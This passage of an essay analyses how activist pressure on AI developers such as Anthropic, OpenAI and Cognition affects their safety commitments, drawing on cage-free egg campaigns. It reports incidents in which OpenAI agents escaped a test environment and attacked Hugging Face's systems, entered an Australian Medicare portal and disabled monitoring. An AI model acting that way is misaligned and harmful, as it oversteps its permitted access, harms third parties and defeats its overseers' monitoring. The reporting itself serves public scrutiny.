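The change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund explain that earlier versions already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. The stronger safeguards planned for future models, such as security good enough to stop a government from stealing the model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

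In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone.

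Many outsiders attributed the change simply to competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that gave this explanation, and calls it oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic itself cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

Accounts differ on why competition mattered to Anthropic. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the company was showing customers that it was "open for business". Either motive could explain why Anthropic dropped the promise, so the decision alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

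Neither account blames activists, but there is an indirect connection, because companies keep public promises partly to avoid the criticism they expect if they break them. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. By removing the promise before reaching the higher thresholds, Anthropic avoided having to either pause or face that scrutiny. This resembles one of the responses the worry predicts, in which a company keeps its framework but removes the part outsiders could hold it to.

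But a company mainly trying to avoid criticism would not have added the new requirements in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must now report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and publish a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. The goals are safer to miss because they are not binding, but the reports are riskier for Anthropic because they must describe gaps between its safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. Competition is therefore a better explanation than fear of campaigns.

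The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to find out how dangerous its models were. Once it declared that a model had reached a threshold, it had to introduce costly safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund report that the company saw this as an incentive not to make such declarations. Managers in Lyon and Maxwell's model had the same reason to avoid environmental management systems that would reveal their failures. Anthropic's incentive came from its own rule and would have existed without activists.

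Weakening the promise also drew criticism. According to thezvi, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. If that happens, Anthropic's example will have discouraged other developers more directly than any campaign has.

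Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would not start the initial training of its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. It wanted time to strengthen its security and the model's alignment (getting it to behave as intended). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

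*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and then, in the same year, chose to delay a model for safety reasons. Judging the company requires looking at both decisions, because its published commitments don't reveal the delay, and the delay doesn't reveal that outsiders can no longer predict the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained that earlier slowdowns were unpredictable. In comments to Fortune (2026), he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

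It is unclear how much outside pressure contributed to the delay. The hunger strike had begun more than a year earlier. The July petition was more recent, but it came from inside the industry, and Amodei himself had signed it. Criticism of the February change may also have made the company want to prove that it would still slow down. Amodei's explanation, that the company wanted a higher standard, is compatible with all of these influences.

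### What disclosure cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused its training in response, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, it introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally and disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

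By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Critics could object to the incidents or to the delay in reporting them. Attacking OpenAI for reporting them at all would be worse for safety.

Those objections are hard to separate in practice when only the company knows about an incident, because reporting it also brings punishment for the incident itself. Even if the critics are punishing only the harm, the manager will still see that the trouble began with the report.

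On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. It took at least 29 more days to notify Australia, which it did by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

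The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the breach and the delay. Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he called the company's slowness and its manner of notifying the government unacceptable. He also said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The complaint about slowness encourages companies to report sooner. The possibility of charges has a less certain effect, because Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, and the government might never have found out if OpenAI had said nothing.

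Whether a company is better off reporting an incident depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose it loses *D* if it reports promptly and *C* if it hides the incident and someone exposes it, which happens with probability *q*. Reporting is better when *D* is less than *qC*. If *C* is twice *D*, that requires a chance of exposure above 50 percent, and if *C* is four times *D*, above 25 percent. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was another company, which carried out its own investigation, so *q* was close to 1. For the Medicare breach, *q* may have been very low.

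California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, also combined complaints about harm and honesty. The state accused OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of deceiving the public about its practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

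The state used OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone reports that the complaint cited the company's admission that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might well respond by advising it to publish less. The complaint also used OpenAI's earlier promises as evidence, accusing the company of violating its own policies.

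However, on honesty, the state accused OpenAI of disclosing too little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. If those allegations are right, part of the suit punishes secrecy. A developer could avoid that part by publishing more, but this would strengthen the part about dangerous testing.

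OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives this claim some support, relaying an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. But according to the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company over two and a half days. An incident on that scale would probably have brought a lawsuit whether or not OpenAI had a disclosure page.

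OpenAI kept disclosing cases after the first rebukes. Albanese criticised it on 24 September, when California was already investigating, and the company disclosed four more cases in mid-October. It also reported an incident of 6 October within ten days, compared with 83 days for the Medicare breach. One fast report does not establish a trend, and that incident was easier to spot because it occurred in OpenAI's own evaluations. Still, the early evidence suggests that pressure led OpenAI to publish more, and perhaps faster. The company may have been more guarded with investigators, who could use what they learned in court.

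It is too soon to know the effect of the lawsuit itself, since less than three weeks had passed by early December. A suit that could take away profits is also a much stronger threat than a prime minister's displeasure.

### How much six companies can show

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. OpenAI's continued disclosures show that punishing a developer after it reports misconduct does not always stop it from disclosing more. Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can act more cautiously while promising less. The boycott calls and the Pentagon dispute show that people with no interest in AI safety campaigns also penalize developers for caution.

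Evidence from six companies cannot show how often any of this happens, or how much safer the developers would be if activists had chosen other targets. Every developer sees the same news, so there is no comparison group that hasn't heard about the campaigns. The early adopters are also the most capable developers and the ones whose statements attract the most attention. More years of events at the same six companies would not separate these explanations unless some of the companies' relative positions changed, for example if a developer with no framework became the most capable.

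The most worrying response would be for a developer to avoid looking for dangers or misconduct. This would be hard to detect, because in a table like the one above, that developer would look the same as one whose models behave well.

California's suit gives researchers a chance to look for a deterrent effect. OpenAI's page of misconduct reports is a structure that other developers could copy, and they have now seen a state use such reports in court. If several start publishing similar reports during 2027 without a law requiring it, fear of punishment is probably weak. If none do, and OpenAI's own reports become rarer or vaguer while its agents do more work, that will be the first good evidence from AI that campaigns against responsive firms discourage safety structures, though it will concern state lawsuits more than activist pressure.

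## Deciding whether to press leaders, laggards or every company

Campaigners have to choose targets before that evidence arrives. They can press leaders (the developers with the strongest safety structures), laggards, or every developer at once. Activists who disagree about targets often also disagree about what a campaign should achieve.

The word "leader" is ambiguous here because Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework and also builds some of the most capable models. Some activists press Anthropic because it has promised more than its rivals, and others because they think its technology is the most dangerous.

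### Pressing leaders

A leader may be more likely to give in to pressure, and its rivals may follow. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist gains most from a target that is likely to concede. A company with strong safety structures is not necessarily receptive to activists, but it has probably hired people who share some of their fears.

In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) gave similar reasons for protesting at Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted the government to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, or companies to stop it voluntarily. Raemon credited Dario Amodei with "real convictions" and urged Anthropic's employees to argue with their leadership or lobby politicians for a law. That appeal would make little sense at a company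 whose staff did not worry about AI.

Raemon also thought that "OpenAI would be less RSI pilled if Anthropic was less so". If so, a concession by Anthropic would slow down both companies. But Raemon offered this only as an impression, and OpenAI could instead use the time to take Anthropic's customers. Amer and Bonardi's finding that companies improve after activists attack a peer doesn't show which would happen, because a London-listed company that cuts its pollution gives its rivals much less of an opening than an AI developer that stops.

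More than 100 people joined the protest, and four were arrested after blocking the entrance, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model. Amodei gave other reasons for the delay, though the timing suggests the protest may have played a part. The company did not agree to stop using AI to develop AI.

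### Pressing laggards

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has argued that activists should spare companies that take a step in the right direction. Johnston objected to a campaign that opposed AI safety frameworks and ran advertisements quoting AI executives on the catastrophic risks of their own technology. Johnston feared that executives would stop talking about the dangers, and that companies would not publish an imperfect safety policy if it brought more backlash than having none. Johnston proposed treating campaigning as a repeated game, in which activists cooperate with a company when it does what they want and punish it only when it does not.

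The Midas Project began in 2024 with the aim of "shining a spotlight on the least responsible AI companies in today's market". Its model was a campaign Johnston had worked on to get American food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Its first major target was Cognition, a start-up whose product, Devin, writes and runs software with little supervision. The group could not find a safety policy from Cognition, and the company did not answer the group's emails. The group demanded that Cognition publish a policy for evaluating the risks of its product, as most leading AI companies had done, and asked supporters to sign a petition and spread the demand on social media.

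Johnston said the group picked Cognition because it made high-risk systems, was far behind on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal campaigners had started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's, and Johnston hoped to do the same with AI companies, only faster.

A commenter on the launch post argued that the group should press the developers that train AI models, because Cognition was building on other companies' models. Johnston basically agreed but said the group was too small to win against those developers yet. Another commenter doubted that a company selling to businesses would care much about its public image, and suggested that AI companies worry more about regulation and losing staff. Johnston replied that animal groups had won 586 commitments from food manufacturers, some of which sell mainly to other businesses.

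The campaign mostly failed. Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may do with a product, but the group had asked how the company tested for danger. In a later appeal for funds, the Midas Project admitted that it did not have a strong record of changing companies' practices. It had started with less than $25,000 and had one full-time employee. Johnston suspected that companies ignore a threat to their reputation until a campaign reaches a critical mass. The second commenter's explanation fits the result equally well, and one campaign can't show which is correct.

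Cognition is no longer small. It reports in *More Devins in More Places* that its revenue is running at $492 million a year, and it lists Goldman Sachs and the US Army among its customers. Campaigners who plan to start with small AI companies and work up may find that their first target has become large before they finish with it. The Midas Project now describes its work as monitoring leading AI companies, and its best-known recent complaint was against OpenAI. This was only a partly new direction, since it had also helped lead a petition against OpenAI in its first year.

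Pressing laggards protects the incentive to adopt safety structures only if the pressure hurts the laggards. If a laggard can ignore the campaign, it is no worse off for having done nothing, and undecided companies have no new reason to adopt.

### Pressing every company

Other activists reject the distinction between leaders and laggards because they think nobody should be building these systems. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in July 2026 and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even this march reached only companies with offices nearby, which again excluded DeepSeek.

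Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed") that activists should not exempt Anthropic. If they brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but left Anthropic alone, Anthropic would be the only developer left, and the activists would in effect have been "winning their race to rule the world" on its behalf. A weaker version of this argument holds even if activists don't destroy any company. If a campaign drives some customers and staff away from three developers, the fourth may pick them up.

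Elmore's second argument applies to Anthropic in particular. A developer that presents itself as the responsible one makes people reluctant to oppose the whole industry, which protects its less careful rivals. On this view, Anthropic's good reputation is harmful, and sparing the company from pressure because of its safety work would add to the harm.

The first argument gives a developer no reason to avoid safety structures, because it would face the same campaign without them. The second argument does penalise a developer for being thought responsible, and Anthropic could escape that part of the criticism if it stopped talking about safety but built the same models. Elmore could reply that even this would help, because the public would then see the industry more clearly. That depends on whether people who lost faith in Anthropic would go on to support a pause or just stop expecting anything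 from AI companies, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Whose concession spreads furthest

An activist who wants a practice to spread should care who adopts it first. In 2008, Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford published a study of how health benefits for employees' same-sex partners spread among Fortune 500 companies. No major company offered these benefits in 1990, but more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did by early 2004, according to *Working It Out* (2004). Most companies that adopted the benefits did so only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees pressed them to.

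Briscoe and Safford found that adoption by companies known for resisting activism spread the practice further than adoption by receptive companies. They called this the Nixon-in-China effect, because few people could attribute the anti-communist president's visit to Beijing to sympathy for communism. Peers can assume that a receptive company adopted a contentious practice because it gave in as usual, but they have more reason to think the practice is becoming normal when a company that usually fights activists adopts it.

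This finding is a reason to press companies known for resisting activists. These companies are not necessarily laggards, so the finding supports targeting a laggard only if it also has that reputation.

Safety frameworks are a partial counterexample. Other companies adopted them after Anthropic did, even though few could have been surprised that a company founded on concern about AI risk went first. But governments were also asking for frameworks. Which company adopts first may matter more for structures that no government has requested and most companies dislike, such as giving outsiders the power to delay a release.

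### Gaining attention and gaining influence

Campaigning against a famous company brings publicity, which does not always change the company's conduct. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024), the research on annual meetings that ProMarket summarised, studied about 2,500 campaigns that 731 advocacy groups ran against 523 American companies between 2010 and 2021. Groups were five to six times more likely to launch a campaign in the week of a company's annual meeting than in other weeks, because press attention is higher then.

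Campaigns on the day of the shareholder meeting brought the groups running them more news coverage, online searches and donations. They also made shareholders more likely to file a related proposal the following year. But they had little effect on the current year's proposals or on the company's environmental and social scores, since most shareholders had already voted. Campaigns in the months before the meeting got less attention, but they raised support for proposals, and the companies' scores later improved.

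Groups that campaign early may simply be better at campaigning, so Fioretti and colleagues also looked at the Fashion Transparency Index, an annual ranking of clothing companies published around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh. The publication date doesn't depend on when a company holds its meeting, so some companies get the publicity early and others late, more or less by chance. The effects were similar in size to those in the full data.

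Younger groups tended to campaign on the day of the meeting, and established ones earlier. In the researchers' model, a group's influence depends on how aware shareholders are of the issue and how credible they think the group is. A new group has little credibility in private negotiations, so it does better to seek attention. Once awareness and credibility have both grown past a certain point, the group gains more by campaigning early. This fits Johnston's suspicion that the Midas Project was too little known to move Cognition. It also suggests that Cognition, an obscure start-up, was an awkward first target, because a new group needs publicity and Cognition could not provide much.

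The trade-off concerns when to campaign, but the study found no similar pattern in which companies groups targeted. Experienced groups did not target larger, better-known or worse-behaved companies than beginners did, so they were not working their way up from easy companies to hard ones the way Johnston had planned to. However, more than half of the groups ran only one campaign in the data, so the evidence about how groups develop comes from a minority of them.

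The protest at Anthropic took place on the day its shares began trading. That timing was good for getting attention but gave protesters little influence over investors, who had already decided whether to buy at the offering. As a listed company, Anthropic will hold annual meetings at which outside shareholders can vote, and campaigners who want to affect those votes should start months ahead. Fioretti and colleagues' results may not fully apply to Anthropic. They found that campaigns worked best where ownership was neither very concentrated nor very scattered, and a trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

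### A procedure for choosing a target

A campaigner should start by writing down what would count as success. "Make AI safer" is too vague to guide the choice of target. If the goal is for every frontier developer to report serious incidents within 30 days, the campaigner should press the companies that report late or never. If the goal is for Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, Anthropic is the only possible target, but the campaigner should then explain why that promise matters more than a first promise from another company.

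The next step is to compare all the developers on the conduct named in the goal. Campaigners often use whatever information is available, which makes the most open company look worst. Ranking developers by the number of known incidents, for example, would put OpenAI near the bottom because it publishes its incidents. It would be fairer to compare whether each developer reports incidents at all, and how many days it takes to disclose them after discovery. The campaigner should count no answer as a failure instead of leaving a blank. The Midas Project did this with Cognition, and its main complaint was the company's silence.

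The campaigner then has to estimate the chance of a concession and its effect on rivals. Let *p* be the chance that the target gives in, *D* the improvement at the target if it does, and *S* the resulting improvement at its rivals. Let *W* be the change at the rivals if the target refuses, which is negative if they learn to avoid adopting anything activists could attack. The expected improvement is

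*p*(*D* + *S*) + (1 − *p*)*W*.

The numbers below are points on an invented scale of safety practice. The leader has less room to improve but is more likely to give in, and if it refuses, attacking it deters its rivals a little. The laggard is known for resisting activists, so a concession from it would spread further.

| | Chance of concession | Improvement at target | Improvement at rivals | Change at rivals after a refusal | Expected improvement |
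|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50% | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Resistant laggard | 20% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |

The two targets are almost equally good, although the leader is more than twice as likely to concede. The laggard is the better choice as long as its chance of conceding is above 19 percent. If attacking the leader deterred nobody, the leader's total would rise to 2, and the laggard would need a 25 percent chance of conceding to match it. If the laggard's concession spread no further than the leader's, the laggard's total would fall to 1.2. Few campaigners can tell a 19 percent chance from a 25 percent chance, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding which guess the decision depends on. It also leaves out the cost of each campaign, and a campaign against a resistant company usually takes longer.

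Before going ahead, a campaigner should check whether they chose the target for its conduct or for its openness. The campaign gives other companies a reason to keep quiet if it would not go ahead against a company that did the same things but said nothing about them, or if it would continue after the target changed its conduct but kept talking.

A November 2026 statement against Anthropic shows why the answer can be mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), chair Max Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, asks Anthropic to stop and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. This complaint is about conduct and would apply even to a company that had never mentioned the danger.

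But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. The institute cites the company's 2023 warning about using AI in AI research, the disclosure in its stock market filing that Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code, and an employee's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Activists have to use such material because companies rarely admit to anything else. However, Tegmark accuses Anthropic of having "two faces" because it warns the public while pressing ahead, and a company could answer that charge by dropping the warnings. The statement also gives no comparable history for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a reader cannot check whether Anthropic has behaved worse than they have or is just better documented.

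### When the demand is a halt

Each developer that improves its safety structures makes the public safer. If three of six developers start testing their models properly, the public benefits even if the other three do nothing. A halt is different because any developer that carries on could cause the harm that supporters of a halt fear. Stopping five of six would gain some time, perhaps a lot if the sixth no longer felt it was in a race, but it would not remove the threat. Elmore's first argument is therefore much stronger for a halt than for a better framework.

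Companies are less likely to agree to stop development than to publish an incident report, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals. If six developers each independently had an even chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all six would agree would be about 1.6 percent. They would be more likely to agree if each could make its halt conditional on the others'. Anthropic has said it would want something like this. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, the company called on the whole industry in June 2026 to prepare to slow down together in case AI systems start developing the next generation of AI.

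A coordinated halt probably needs a government, because the antitrust suit of September 2026 showed that an agreement among companies is legally risky. Many activists have adjusted their demands to reflect this. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), protesters outside OpenAI in October 2026 wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and also called on Congress to regulate. When a protest at a company is partly aimed at lawmakers, activists can reasonably choose the company for the attention it brings.

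Campaigners can also ask a company for political support instead of a unilateral stop. A receptive leader is a sensible target for that request, because a developer that already says it wants a coordinated slowdown can lobby for one without giving its rivals an advantage. The choice depends on whether politicians listen to the company and has little to do with its safety structures.

A hunger strike outside Anthropic in late 2026 combined both kinds of demand. Elliot Callender began it on 23 November and was on the tenth day on 2 December (Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026)). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis 2026) reported that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI and to put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. No listed company could plausibly agree to that. But Callender set eight conditions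 and promised to end the strike if any one was met, and Anthropic could have met at least one on its own (TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026)).

A promise to stop after one concession partly solves the hold-up problem, although Callender could not make that promise for other critics. Callender also planned to go on to OpenAI, and told Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, that a strike of 40 days or more would be bad press for Anthropic. That threat works best against a company that cares about looking humane, so even a campaign to stop all development can put the most pressure on the developer with the most reputation to lose.

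Activists who want a halt can limit this effect by choosing targets based on how capable a developer's models are and how fast they are advancing, and by treating safety frameworks as irrelevant. Attacking the frameworks is riskier. Johnston thinks radical demands can make moderate ones more acceptable to the public, but not when the radicals attack the moderate reform itself. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam only spread the belief that the reform was meaningless, although it cut the hens' hours of suffering by nearly half. A group can tell the public that no framework makes superintelligence safe enough to build, and still avoid suggesting that a developer with a framework is worse than one without.

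## Rewarding adopters without ending scrutiny

A developer that grants a demand should end up better off than one that refuses it. Activists can either hurt the developer that refuses or reward the one that agrees. But companies may learn to collect the reward without doing much for it.

Before founding the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston warned in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that activists can easily push companies to "do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". Johnston compared this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the wording of its goal while defeating the purpose. The post's main example was the advertisements that quoted AI executives on the dangers of their technology.

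Some readers disagreed. One replied that if executives think their product could kill everyone, the public is entitled to ask why they are building it. Johnston agreed that people should know, but thought the advertisements were mainly meant to punish one company for an inadequate safety policy. Another reader thought there was almost no risk of executives going quiet, because that would let someone else control the debate. That reader wanted more rewards and more punishments at the same time, from different groups.

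Executives have kept talking about the dangers since then, which supports the second reader on that point. But companies may be quicker to drop published commitments, such as testing thresholds, than to stop speaking publicly about the dangers.

### What activists can offer

Public credit is the easiest reward to give. Johnston's example is a press release in which the animal group Mercy For Animals "commends" the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising better treatment of chickens. Johnston doubted that its writer thought Popeyes had solved the problem. The praise signaled to Popeyes and its competitors that a company would be treated better if it moved ahead of its rivals. If Mercy For Animals had demanded more on the same day, the companies would have had reason to think that progress brought no reward.

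A good rating lasts longer than a press release and is more useful to investors and journalists, because it compares a company with its rivals. Ending a campaign helps a company only as much as the campaign was hurting it, so a small group that the company already ignores has little to offer by stopping.

Customers and recruits are worth more to an AI developer, but activists have less control over them. Activists could persuade a university or a hospital to buy only from developers that publish certain test results, a rule that would outlast a burst of public enthusiasm. They can also recommend employers to young researchers. Recruits who care about safety then scrutinize the developer themselves, since they see what outsiders can't and may criticize it publicly when they leave, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI.

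The timing of a reward matters as much as its size. Suppose activists can offer a company benefits worth $10 million, and keeping the promise they want would cost it $6 million. If they give all the benefits when the company makes the promise, it gains nothing more by keeping it. If they give $2 million for making the promise and $8 million for keeping it, the company is $2 million better off keeping it than breaking it. Activists can rarely value their benefits this precisely, but they can save their warmest praise until the company has kept its promise.

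### How cage-free campaigns reward and punish

Campaigns for cage-free eggs are the best-documented attempt to reward companies for agreeing to change while continuing to scrutinize them. Advocacy groups demand that a company stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated year. Once the company agrees, the groups stop campaigning against it and start tracking its progress. If it misses the deadline or stops reporting progress, they may resume the campaign.

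The restaurant chain Wagamama went through the later part of this cycle. In 2024 the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, campaigned against Wagamama and three other companies that were behind on their pledges. Animal Equality (2024), a member of the campaign, reported that Wagamama had reaffirmed its commitment, which would affect about 40,000 hens a year. The groups accepted that its deadlines in Asia and the Middle East might have to move, and offered to help set new ones. Norwegian Cruise Line, another of the four, remained a target and was one of six companies listed in The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, a recent petition against brands that are abandoning their pledges.

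According to Polanco (2026), in *Tactics In Practice*, companies had fulfilled 64 percent of the cage-free pledges with deadlines before 2026 by 2 February 2026. The alliance's 2025 count was much higher, at 92 percent of pledges due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year before (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

The fall from 92 to 64 percent came after a large group of pledges fell due at the end of 2025, about a month before the newer count. Some companies had probably finished but not yet reported it, and others will finish late. The companies with 2025 deadlines may also have had a harder job. The fall does not mean that companies started breaking promises they had kept. Both figures count companies, so a small café chain that keeps its promise counts as much as a supermarket that breaks one.

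Animal groups have had far less success with the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards for chickens raised for meat that includes slower-growing breeds and more space. Companies had met only 6 percent of the pledges that were due. Buying different eggs changes the price of one ingredient, whereas the chicken standards change how farmers breed, house and slaughter the animals. A group that praised companies equally for egg and chicken pledges would have given far too much credit for the chicken pledges.

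Campaigns were not the only cause of the shift to cage-free eggs either. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) notes that eleven American states now restrict cages, so a company selling in those states would have had to change some of its egg buying anyway.

Advocacy groups continue to track companies after the deadline. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) describes a Humane League report that sorts food manufacturers into a "Hall of Fame" and a "Hall of Shame". Hershey, which has used only cage-free eggs since 2022, is in the Hall of Fame. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods are in the Hall of Shame because they removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed the 2025 deadline, so removing a policy did not get either company off the list. Humane World for Animals'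 *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* also criticised the grocer for missing its 2025 deadline, and in June the Humane League escalated a national campaign against Harris Teeter, a chain that Kroger owns (The Humane League's *Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign* (2026)).

Unilever shows that a company can be rewarded early for a commitment and still drop it. In March 2018 it promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Unilever cage-free eggs campaign*, the promise helped position it as an industry leader. In 2024 The Humane League still listed it among the companies doing well. Unilever now reports buying only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, covering 2023, is 7 percent, and it has said it will end the global commitment.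 It has joined Norwegian Cruise Line on the list of six.

That list includes only companies that made a promise, a flaw that AI campaigners should avoid copying. A rival that buys caged eggs everywhere but never made a pledge cannot appear on it. Anyone who looked only at lists of broken promises would therefore think Unilever was among the worst egg buyers in the world. Animal groups partly correct this imbalance by also campaigning against companies without pledges.

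The most open companies also give critics evidence to use against them. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a release from advocates who gathered in Bangkok, criticises ten companies that have not confirmed meeting their pledges in Asia. Because IHG publishes figures for both regions, the release can contrast its hotels in the United States, 99.2 percent of which met the company's commitment in 2025, with those in Greater China, where none did. The Humane League partly addresses this problem by listing "not reporting" as a separate failure, so a company can't improve its standing by withholding a bad number, though it may still get fewer headlines.

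### Why AI promises are harder to check

A commitment to "test the model adequately" is less clearly defined and harder to verify than a commitment to buy cage-free eggs. A hen is either in a cage or not, and a buyer's invoices show which farms supplied the eggs. But two laboratories can run a test with the same name and get different results because one tried harder to draw out a dangerous ability. A passed test may also establish very little, as Anthropic found with its quick tests in biology.

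Cage-free standards also stay much the same from year to year, whereas AI tests go out of date. Activists who promise never to ask for more would have to accept obsolete tests, but if they promise nothing, they recreate the hold-up problem.

Costs are also harder for a developer to predict. A food company can estimate the price of different eggs before it agrees to switch. A developer that promises to delay a model until it passes a test does not know how long the delay will last or what its rivals will do during it. A campaign that costs its target a few million dollars might be enough to make a food company change its eggs but far too little to make a developer delay a model.

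Activists can make compliance easier to check by asking for procedures instead of outcomes. For example, they could ask a developer to publish the results of a named set of tests on the day it releases a model, say who ran them, and explain any test it left out. An outsider could check each part within an hour. This wouldn't show whether the tests were any good, but the developer could no longer satisfy the demand with a statement of principle.

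An independent body could choose the tests. Animal groups faced a similar difficulty when they wanted companies to use slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best. They asked companies to commit to breeds that a certifier would approve after further research. An AI developer could likewise promise to run whichever tests an agreed body approves each year. The developer would then know who could change the requirements and when, though not what the next tests would be.

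The Open Wing Alliance can make a broader promise than any one member could because it coordinates many groups that want the same thing. AI critics want different things and would struggle to form such a coalition, so no single group can promise that the others will stop targeting a company.

A group can still make a narrow promise about its own conduct. For example, it might agree not to campaign over testing for a year if the developer publishes the full results for each new model, but remain free to criticise the developer over lobbying or security. The group should also say that it will keep reading the results. Otherwise, the developer may feel betrayed when the group first criticises it, and supporters may think the group has let them down by staying quiet.

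### Dividing the work between groups

One group can threaten companies while another rewards them. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao divided these jobs between a confrontational group and a cooperative one. A stronger threat from the confrontational group makes a partnership with the cooperative group more valuable to a company. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect.

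In their internet privacy game, the cooperative group's endorsement was worth $20 to the firm it chose. A firm should therefore offer to give up advertising revenue to protect privacy, up to $20 plus the harm from the campaign it would avoid.

| Spent on the campaign | Harm threatened | Predicted offer to the cooperative group |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $50 |
| $20 | $45 | $65 |
| $30 | $52 | $72 |

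Participants playing the firms offered $8 to $14 less than this on average.

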